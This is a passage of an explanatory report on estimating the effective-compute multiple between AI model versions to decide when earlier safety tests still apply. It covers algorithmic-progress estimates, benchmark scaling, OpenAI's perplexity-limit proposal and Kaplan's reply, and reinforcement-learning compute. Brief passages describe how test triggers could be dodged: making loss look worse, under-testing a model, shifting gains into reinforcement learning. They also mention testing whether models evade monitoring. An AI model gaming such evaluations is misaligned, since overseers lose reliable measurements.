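Two of the study's stated limitations make it a poor guide to a single model version. It can't separate better algorithms from better data, and it can't give reliable figures for short periods or particular innovations. A developer comparing A and B usually wants a figure that covers a few months and a known list of changes.

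Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a deeper problem with the fit, which assumes that all developers in the same year have equally good algorithms. In reality, some developers have better algorithms than others, and developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. The fit underestimates algorithmic progress if the better developers also use more data, because it attributes gains from algorithms to data, and overestimates progress if they use less data because they can win without it.

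The bias could be large. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation. Whitfill also compared one of the fitted exponents, about 0.04, with the 0.37 that researchers had found in controlled experiments. A first-pass correction would divide the growth rate by nine, reducing the study's estimate from about 2.7x a year to 1.1x. Whitfill warns against taking that figure too seriously, because the original study attributes the discrepancy to the size of the models in its data. Whitfill suggests either running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or looking in published data for something that changed how much compute developers used without changing their algorithms.

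### What the experiments found

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments in which they chose both the compute and the algorithm. They began with ablations, in which a researcher removes or replaces one component of a recipe and measures how much more compute the model then needs. They tested a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. Most changes had small effects. A newer activation function (the simple curve applied inside each layer) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by 1.44. The largest reductions were 1.87x, from normalizing the model's internal signals at a different point, and 1.67x, from a better optimizer.

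They then tested the changes together. The full modern recipe needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced, but multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7x. For a smaller set of changes within the Transformer, multiplication predicted 3.55x and the measured gain was 1.33x. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much better modern engines are. A developer who multiplies its own ablation results is likely to overstate K in the same way. Overstating K is safer than understating it, but an overestimate of nearly three times would make a 4x rule behave like a 1.5x rule.

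The 1.33x estimate is uncertain. It comes from curves fitted across several model sizes, while individual training runs gave 2.7x for the same comparison. For a release with twice the training compute, using 2.7x instead of 1.33x would raise K from 2.7 to 5.4.

To see whether gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained families of LSTMs and Transformers with up to about 29 million parameters. The Transformers' reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 and the LSTMs' with one of 0.067. Putting these into the formula for f gives

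1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093 ≈ 0.28

so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The measured advantage grew from 7.9x at a fairly high loss to 29x at a lower one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, it reached 352x.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided their compute. Developers who followed influential advice from 2020 put too much of any extra compute into larger models and too little into more data. Better advice followed in 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to it gave a 3.7x gain at the 2023 scale. Everything else they included gave a 2.6x gain. The three factors multiply to about 3,360x, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale. With only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain for the same period would be around 20x.

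These totals depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the scale they are meant to describe, and that scale dependence might change with scale. The researchers' own checks support the objection. When they made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller and kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x.

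The extrapolated experiments also conflict with earlier statistical work. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated the Transformer's advantage at 6.6x for a budget of 10^22 FLOP, with a 95% interval of 3.2x to 28.2x, while extrapolating the experiments gives 352x at almost the same budget. The statistical model gave all architectures the same exponents, so it could not have detected a difference in slope. That is a good reason to doubt its low estimate, but it isn't evidence that 352x is right. The experiments show that f can grow with scale, but they don't establish its value at the scale of a current flagship model.

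Even the 88% could be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2x gain from mixture-of-experts designs, based on earlier studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20x at 10^20 FLOP. Both found that the gain grows with scale. A developer that moved from a dense A to a mixture-of-experts B could find published support for a gain of 2x, 7x or 20x from that change alone.

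### Which recipe to measure against

When f depends on scale, K depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers that are otherwise built the same way. Their algorithmic efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against dense Transformers, assuming a constant 2x gain over them.

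The same thing can happen with a single pair of models. Suppose A and B use exactly the same recipe and B has 3x the training compute. With A's recipe as the baseline, K = 3. With an LSTM baseline and the exponents above, it is

K = 3^(0.093 ÷ 0.067) ≈ 4.6

Whether the developer passes a 4x trigger would depend on a baseline unrelated to either model. A's recipe is the natural baseline for deciding whether A's test results still apply. An older baseline may suit a long historical series, but using one credits B with benefits of scale that A's recipe would have provided anyway.

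### How much of the gain comes from data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), a blog post by Beren Millidge, argues that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that mostly came from better training data. Millidge points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge acknowledges that the argument rests on experience, and the post gives no detailed data. It proposes testing the claim by training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same amount of compute.

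Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of that test. They combined public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Newer data gave a 12.0x gain and newer model recipes gave 3.7x. The product of these gains is 44x, but the joint improvement they report is 1.57x a year for six years, or about 15x. As in the ablations, multiplying the separate gains overstates the joint improvement, here by a factor of almost three.

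Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also expect different results on other tests, such as coding. So the experiment supports Millidge's argument when applied to small models and general knowledge, but doesn't show whether it holds for the largest models.

In comparing two versions, the source of a gain matters as well as its size. If B is better mainly because it trained on different text, the same-training premise is in doubt even if K is small. A more efficient optimizer could produce the same K without changing the training text.

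### A worked example

Suppose B comes out six months after A, has 1.5x the training compute, and uses a new recipe whose gain nobody has measured. An outside reviewer might estimate that gain from a published rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by a factor of g each year, it does so by √g in six months, so K = 1.5 × √g.

Estimates of the yearly algorithmic gain differ in what they cover. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate about 3.5x a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though Epoch calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. It finds 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to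 2025 and forecasts 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Gain in six months | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small public models | 1.57x | 1.25x | 1.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, against an LSTM | 2.1x | 1.45x | 2.2 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7x | 1.64x | 2.5 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 1.87x | 2.8 |
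| Epoch AI, best guess | 10x | 3.16x | 4.7 |
| MIRI, catching up | 20x | 4.47x | 6.7 |

The same model therefore falls below a 2x trigger at the lowest rate and above a 6x trigger at the highest. Epoch AI's interval alone would put K between 2.1 and 10.6.

The catch-up rate is the least suitable for a flagship model, because companies that are catching up can copy published methods and distill from stronger models, and neither helps much with reaching a new level. Catch-up estimates also rest on few models. Epoch AI mentions that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after its release with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a rate of 5^12, or about 240 million times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, but it got a very wide range of rates and had too little data to check whether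 the gain depended on scale. A catch-up rate is more relevant when B is a small, cheap model meant to match an existing one.

Now suppose the developer measures the gain itself. Training A took 10^25 FLOP and B took 1.5 × 10^25. In a test where the old recipe uses 10^21 FLOP, the whole new recipe matches it with 1.5 times less. If the gain is the same at every scale, K is 1.5 × 1.5, or about 2.3. But the test was ten thousand times smaller than A's training run. Let the gain be

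f(C) = 1.5 × (C ÷ 10^21)^γ

where γ is the slope, equal to 1 − α/α′ in the earlier formula. Solving for C* gives the following values of K. The last column repeats the calculation for a test at 10^23 FLOP that found the same 1.5x gain.

| Slope γ | Change in the gain per tenfold increase in compute | K from a test at 10^21 FLOP | K from a test at 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | Falls 11% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
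| 0 | None | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | Rises 12% | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | Rises 26% | 6.9 | 4.1 |

These slopes are small, corresponding to new exponents between about 0.089 and 0.103 when the baseline exponent is 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues found 0.089 for their older Transformer recipe and 0.093 for the modern one, and reasonably treated the difference as negligible over the range they tested. Over four further orders of magnitude, a difference of that size would multiply the gain by about 1.5. So a developer can measure a gain accurately at small scale, see no obvious change in slope, and still not know whether its model has crossed a 4x trigger.

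The larger test, in which the old recipe's run uses 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of A's training compute, narrows the range for K from 1.4–6.9 to 1.7–4.1. With 1.5x the training compute, K stays below 4 as long as the gain is below 2.67x, so the developer only needs the test to show whether the gain at full scale could be that large, not its exact size.

### What a developer can measure for itself

A developer can run both recipes, which an outsider usually can't. It should train one series of models with A's recipe and another with B's, each at several compute budgets, and compare the complete recipes before looking at individual changes. Patel and Han's setup is a reasonable minimum. They used five budgets, each a little over three times the last, and repeated each run from at least three random starting points to see how much the results varied by chance.

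Both recipes need equally careful tuning. Engineers tend to put more effort into the new one, and a poorly tuned baseline makes the gain look larger than it is. Hernandez and Brown's learning-rate adjustment shows how much a single setting can matter. If the two recipes use different data, the developer also needs to compare the models on a common set of tests, because some text is easier to predict and each model's loss on its own data isn't directly comparable.

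Small tests can underestimate or overestimate how much a change will help at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a scale-dependent improvement may look modest in small runs, and that some changes might hurt small models but help large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Before relying on a small-scale gain, a developer could check how well its earlier small tests predicted the gains in its finished models.

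Outside estimates are a weak substitute for these measurements. They average over many developers and several years, so they can't show whether B contains an unusually large improvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that leading companies regularly find small improvements worth about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in the field, and notes that estimates of training compute for models since 2024 are also uncertain. Most published rates also provide little information about reinforcement learning.

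Outside estimates can still help a reviewer notice a claim that needs explaining. If a developer reports a gain of 1.05x after six months of work and a complete change of training data, the reviewer should ask at what scale it ran the tests, against which recipe, and on what tasks. If the developer can't say, the reviewer has only the published range and should assume a value in the upper part of that range, because overestimating K leads to an unnecessary round of tests, while underestimating it could lead to a model being released based on results that no longer apply.

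## Estimating effective compute from test results

A developer can also estimate K from B's test results, without listing or measuring the improvements in B's recipe, by estimating how much compute A's recipe would have needed to do as well as B. Anthropic took this approach in its 2025 policy. It defined a model as having K times the effective compute of an earlier one if its performance had improved by as much as the earlier model's would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question, and the definition doesn't specify which tests to use, how to weight them or how to fit the curve relating compute to performance.

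The main advantage is that the developer tests B at full size and doesn't have to extrapolate a gain from small experiments. The method also works without a FLOP count for B, a figure outsiders often get wrong. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, far less than outsiders had assumed.

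### Inverting the baseline curve

The developer trains a series of smaller models with A's recipe, measures their loss on text that none of them has seen, and fits the curve used earlier:

loss = E + a × C^(−α)

A should be one of the points. If a curve fitted to the small models misses A, there is little reason to trust it beyond A. The developer then measures B's loss on the same text and subtracts E from both losses, which leaves the reducible losses R(A) and R(B). Solving the curve for compute gives

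K = (R(A) ÷ R(B))^(1/α)

Suppose that R(A) is 0.5 and α is 0.05. Four times the compute would lower the reducible loss to 0.5 × 4^(−0.05), or about 0.467. So if B's reducible loss is 0.467, K is about 4.

Small errors in the reducible loss cause large errors in K because the calculation raises a ratio to the power 1/α, which is 20 here. A 1% error in the loss becomes an error of about 22% in K. The table shows what the developer would infer if the true K were 4.

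| Error in B's measured loss | Inferred K |
|---|---|
| ±0.001 | 3.8 to 4.2 |
| ±0.005 | 3.2 to 5.0 |
| ±0.01 | 2.6 to 6.2 |

If the irreducible loss is 1.5, an error of 0.005 is a quarter of a percent of the total loss, but it is enough to move the estimate for B across a 4x trigger. Errors matter more as models improve. Once A's reducible loss has fallen to 0.25, an error of 0.005 distorts the estimate as much as 0.01 does in the table. The estimate also depends on the fitted exponent. If the true value is 0.05 and the developer uses 0.045 or 0.055, a K of 4 comes out as 4.7 or 3.5.

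Any K above 1 also involves some extrapolation, because A is usually the largest model that the developer trained with A's recipe. A K of 4 requires assuming that the curve holds for another factor of four in compute, which is modest compared with the ten-thousandfold gap in the earlier worked example. A K of 100 requires a much bigger assumption, since A's recipe might run out of good training text long before reaching 100 times A's compute. B's loss could even be below the fitted E, in which case the formula has no solution, because no amount of compute on that curve would reach B's loss.

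Both losses must also be in the same units. Developers usually average the loss over tokens, and two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose A splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and B splits it into 1,250 tokens with an average loss of 0.76. B's average is lower, but its total loss on the passage is 950, compared with 900 for A. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by dividing each model's total loss by the same number of tokens. Using A's 1,000 tokens, B's corrected loss is 0.95, so B predicts this passage slightly worse than A does.

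### Combining many benchmarks into one score

Pretraining loss describes only how well a model predicts text before post-training. For finished models, the usual evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard scored tests. Individual benchmarks soon become too easy, and testers rarely run the same set on old and new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, deals with this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. It predicts each score with the formula given earlier for capability, σ(a(θ − b)), where b is now the difficulty of a whole benchmark and a is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 2, a model at 1.60 should score 31% and a model at 2.65 should score 79%.

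The researchers fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The original GPT-4 came out at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI publishes an updated version, with different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

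To check whether θ reflects ability beyond the benchmarks, the researchers compared it with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a person. θ predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The median R² was 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison. The combined score therefore predicts time horizons better than a typical benchmark does, though θ and time horizons both lean toward technical work.

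A single score, θ, doesn't capture every difference in what models can do, as the study's residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted scores) show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things. Because two models with the same θ can differ noticeably in what they can do, an equal score is not enough for the capability premise.

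### From a capability score to a compute multiple

Converting a difference in θ into K requires one more quantity, the amount by which θ rises when a developer uses more compute with an unchanged recipe. If θ rises by q for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, then

K = exp((θ(B) − θ(A)) ÷ q)

The study estimated q from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Models in the same family shared a recipe, so differences in θ between them should come from compute. The estimates of q ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 and averaged 0.168. Claude 2.0 has a θ of 1.40 and Claude 3 Opus has a θ of 1.67. The table shows the increase in effective compute that this difference implies with each slope.

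| Source of the slope | q | Rise in θ for a 4x increase | K for Claude 3 Opus over Claude 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 9.5 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.23 | 5.0 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 3.9 |

The same pair of scores passes a 4x trigger with three of these slopes and narrowly misses it with the fourth. The researchers don't know why the Llama 3.1 slope is so low, and are suspicious of it. More importantly, none of these slopes comes from Claude 2.0's recipe. A developer can estimate the slope better by training several sizes of model with A's recipe, giving them all the same post-training, and testing them in the same way as B. Much of the study's data doesn't meet the last condition because outside testers often used different tools and prompts for different models.

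The fit with time horizons gives a rough idea of how much a 4x increase in effective compute matters. The resulting rise of 0.23 in θ corresponds to a time horizon about 2.4 times as long (1.8 to 2.8 times across the range of slopes). A model that could complete one-hour tasks would, after a 4x increase, complete tasks of roughly two to three hours at the same success rate. Many people would want to run new tests after a change of that size.

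### How the tests themselves mislead

Estimates of K become very uncertain when models score near the top of a benchmark. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Even on a test without faulty questions, the S-shaped curve is about five times flatter at 95% than at 50%, so the same error in a score produces about five times the error in θ and in the logarithm of K. An error that would turn 4x into 5x in the middle of the curve would turn it into about 13x near the top. Very hard benchmarks have the same problem near 0%. The developer needs tests on which both A and B score in the middle, which means adding harder tests before scores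 on the old ones get too close to the maximum.

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in the training data. Suppose A and B are equally capable and would each score 60% on unseen questions, but B has seen a tenth of the test's questions and gets all of those right. B then scores 64%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, and with the average q of 0.168, this alone gives an estimated K of 2.7. Overestimating K is the safer mistake. But if A is the contaminated model, K is underestimated, and a true K of 4 appears to be about 1.5. A developer who cleans up its training data between versions could underestimate K in this way without noticing.

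Training aimed at benchmarks has a similar effect even when no test questions leak. If a developer trains B on thousands of problems in the style of a popular coding test, its score may rise more than its usefulness to programmers. The direction of the error again depends on which model had more of this training. The best protection is to run A and B in the same way on a private test written after both finished training, though such a test will be small and so have more random error.

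Estimates may also differ between tests because the models actually improved more in some areas than in others. B's coding loss might match a 6x increase and its science loss a 2x increase. Averaging the two on a log scale gives 3.5x with equal weights and 4.3x if coding counts for 70%, so the choice of weights determines whether B passes a 4x trigger, and any average can hide the jump in coding. To use the weighted mix it planned, Anthropic would have needed to justify the weights based on the dangers it was testing for.

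### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

The choice of measure became a subject of public disagreement in late 2026. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so log-perplexity is the loss itself. To slow development at dangerous points, Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Deciding whether old tests still apply is a different use, but it needs the same kind of measurement.

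OpenAI published its own figures with the proposal. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) explains that OpenAI measured 13 models on held-out text from its own codebase. They find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then roughly seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year.

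These losses can't be converted into effective compute because they were published without a baseline curve. For example, assuming an exponent of 0.05, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 gives a K of about 37 if the irreducible loss is zero and over 1,000 if it is 0.4. OpenAI, unlike an outsider, could narrow this range with a series of models trained on a single recipe.

The measurements may also contain errors that matter at this precision. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), a blog post that welcomes the proposal, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's change in how text is split into tokens. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. Comparisons between companies are harder still. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many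 more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any shared limit.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) mathematically analyzes a more basic gap between perplexity and accuracy. Perplexity penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a more confident new model must be correspondingly more accurate to get a better score. Suppose two models answer questions with two possible answers. Model A gives its preferred answer a probability of 80% and is right 80% of the time, while model B gives its preferred answer 99% and is right 85% of the time. A's loss is 0.50 and B's is 0.70, so B has worse perplexity even though it gets more questions right.

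### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and also published Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as a limit. Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. According to Faisal, Kaplan warns that only the curve's shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units.

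Kaplan's main evidence combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but their scores rise by 22 points, largely because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores lower than o1 or o3, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

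*Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organization, describes Anthropic's version of the index as drawing on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks link the internal data to the public data, so the scores aren't comparable with those that Epoch AI publishes. Small differences between scores may also be noise. On the public index, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the ranges on Anthropic's index are similar, the 3-point difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet could be noise. The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is much less likely to be.

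The two measures give very different values of K between GPT-4o and o3. By pretraining loss, K is close to 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts GPT-4o at 1.77 and o3 at 2.51 on its scale, which converts to a K of about 80 with the average slope, 480 with the lowest and 40 with the highest. OpenAI did not necessarily use anything like 80 times the compute. The Llama slopes suggest that raising the benchmark scores as far through pretraining alone would have taken about that much more, and this extrapolates the slopes well beyond the models they came from. Even so, a developer using pretraining loss could keep all of its old test results, while one using the benchmark scale would need a new round of tests many times over.

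Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually gives a lower bound on its capabilities but no upper bound. A large loss-based K is therefore a good reason to run new tests, but a small one isn't a good reason to skip them unless post-training has hardly changed. Anthropic's 2025 policy had the same weakness if its measure covered only pretraining, and its six-month clause for fine-tuning was a crude way to compensate.

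Kaplan also argues that companies could easily get around a loss limit. As 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026, in Chinese) describes the argument, a company could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. A developer could similarly lower B's capability scores by putting less effort into testing it, so whoever checks K should ask to see how the developer ran the tests.

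The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another point from Kaplan's post, that companies held back by a limit could use the time to find better training methods. A trigger for new tests also pushes companies toward reinforcement learning, though less strongly. If K counts only pretraining, a company can most easily avoid a round of tests by putting the improvement into reinforcement learning, where the same-training premise is most likely to fail.

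Kaplan would keep sharing loss data but add a capability score measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures for models the public can't use. Of the three additions, only the capability score could be turned into a K, and each company would still have to measure the slope for its own recipe to do so.

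## Counting reinforcement learning after pretraining

Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o and o3 show how much a model can improve while its pretraining loss stays the same. Reinforcement learning starts from the base model that pretraining produces, so a developer can make the model much better at reasoning or at agent tasks (long jobs in which a model uses tools and acts by itself) without adding pretraining compute. If the trigger for new tests counts only pretraining, K is 1 however much the model improves.

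According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's base model, and OpenAI got 18 months of gains from post-training alone. But Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* considers it very possible that o3 came from a different model, GPT-4.1. If SemiAnalysis is right, a pretraining trigger would not have been triggered during those 18 months.

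### Where the compute goes

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the compute for a reinforcement-learning run into three parts:

total = generating attempts + scoring them + updating the weights

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such run in unusual detail. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for about 5.3 million attempts in total. Simple rules checked the answers, so scoring took very little compute. Scoring takes more compute when another language model does it. *Thomson* (2026) reserved 32 GPUs for a judging model throughout each reinforcement-learning stage and counted them separately in its compute report under the EU guidelines.

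The 6ND formula given earlier covers only the updates. Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, for a total of 8. If a judge of the same size also reads every attempt, the total is about 10. A developer who applies 6ND to the attempts would undercount compute by about 25% without the judge and 40% with it.

GPU-hours aren't a good substitute for FLOP, because chips often run less efficiently in post-training. In *EngGPT2* (2026), post-training took about 1.6% of the GPU-hours but only 0.6% of the FLOP.

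Even with a correct count, two runs with the same FLOP total can be different kinds of training, because they can divide the compute differently. Wilhelm and Kao trained small models on mathematics with a fixed budget and varied this division. With simple rules for scoring, a 3-billion-parameter model earned the most reward when about 72% of the compute went to updates. With a separate model doing the scoring, the best share was about 44%. These percentages come from one model family and few repeated runs, so they may not apply to a flagship model.

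### Why a FLOP buys a different gain

During pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, or about 5.6 million predictions per GPU-hour. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning run took 101,000 GPU-hours, with about 53 scored attempts per GPU-hour. The gap is larger for long tasks. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that when a task takes a million tokens and ends in a pass or fail, reinforcement learning provides about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

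R1-Zero's score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. This training provides little feedback, but all of it concerns whether the model solved the problem, while most pretraining text has nothing to do with competition mathematics.

How much the model learns also depends on what it could already do. DeepSeek's algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

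advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a question 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that solves it 10% of the time. A stronger base model can therefore learn much more from the same reinforcement learning, so there is no fixed ratio for converting reinforcement learning FLOP into pretraining FLOP.

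The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the type of feedback. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training on human preferences mostly affects style and adds a little capability, while training on tasks with checkable answers improves performance on those tasks.

### How much compute developers have used

Leading companies publish little about how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* collects the available clues, and Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* adds an interpretation of the chart that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025.

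| Model | Evidence about reinforcement learning | Compute relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | No published total | Perhaps 1%, in Ord's example |
| o3 | 10x the compute used for o1 | Perhaps 10%, in Ord's example |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 GPU-hours, including R1-Zero and data creation | 5.5% of GPU-hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 GPU-hours | Under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | About 460 million generated tokens | Under 0.01% |
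| Grok 4 | Launch chart | About 100% |

The figure for R1 depends on what counts as its training. The final model's run took 41,000 GPU-hours, or 1.5% of pretraining, and the 5.5% figure also includes the work on R1-Zero. Epoch AI's outside estimate was about 20%, nearly four times DeepSeek's highest figure. The low shares for Llama-Nemotron and Phi-4 are also a misleading guide to effort, because their developers first trained them on reasoning that other models had written.

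Some smaller developers published figures in 2026. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for its reinforcement-learning run, about 1.4% of the recorded total. That total leaves out discarded runs and retries. A share of a few percent is realistic for some models, but Grok 4's share was higher.

### A 5% increase, worked through

Suppose training model A took 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of it pretraining. The developer makes model B by giving A another 0.05 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. B's total training compute is 1.05 times A's.

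On a mathematics test, A scores 30% and B scores 60%. Suppose earlier models show that each doubling of pretraining compute adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) for a score of p. The log-odds rise from −0.85 to 0.41, a gain of 1.25. This is worth 2.5 doublings, so

K = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

On a writing test with the same slope, B's score rises only from 50% to 52%, which gives a K of 1.1. The developer now has four answers for the same pair of models:

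| Measure | K |
|---|---|
| Pretraining compute or loss | 1.0 |
| Total training compute | 1.05 |
| Writing test | 1.1 |
| Mathematics test | 5.7 |

Only the mathematics test passes a 4x trigger. If the developer had spent the extra 5% on pretraining, the mathematics score would have risen from 30% to less than 31%.

Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to scores for OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The estimate was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and, with much variation, around 10x on two mathematics tests. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it studied most likely used less than 20% extra training compute.

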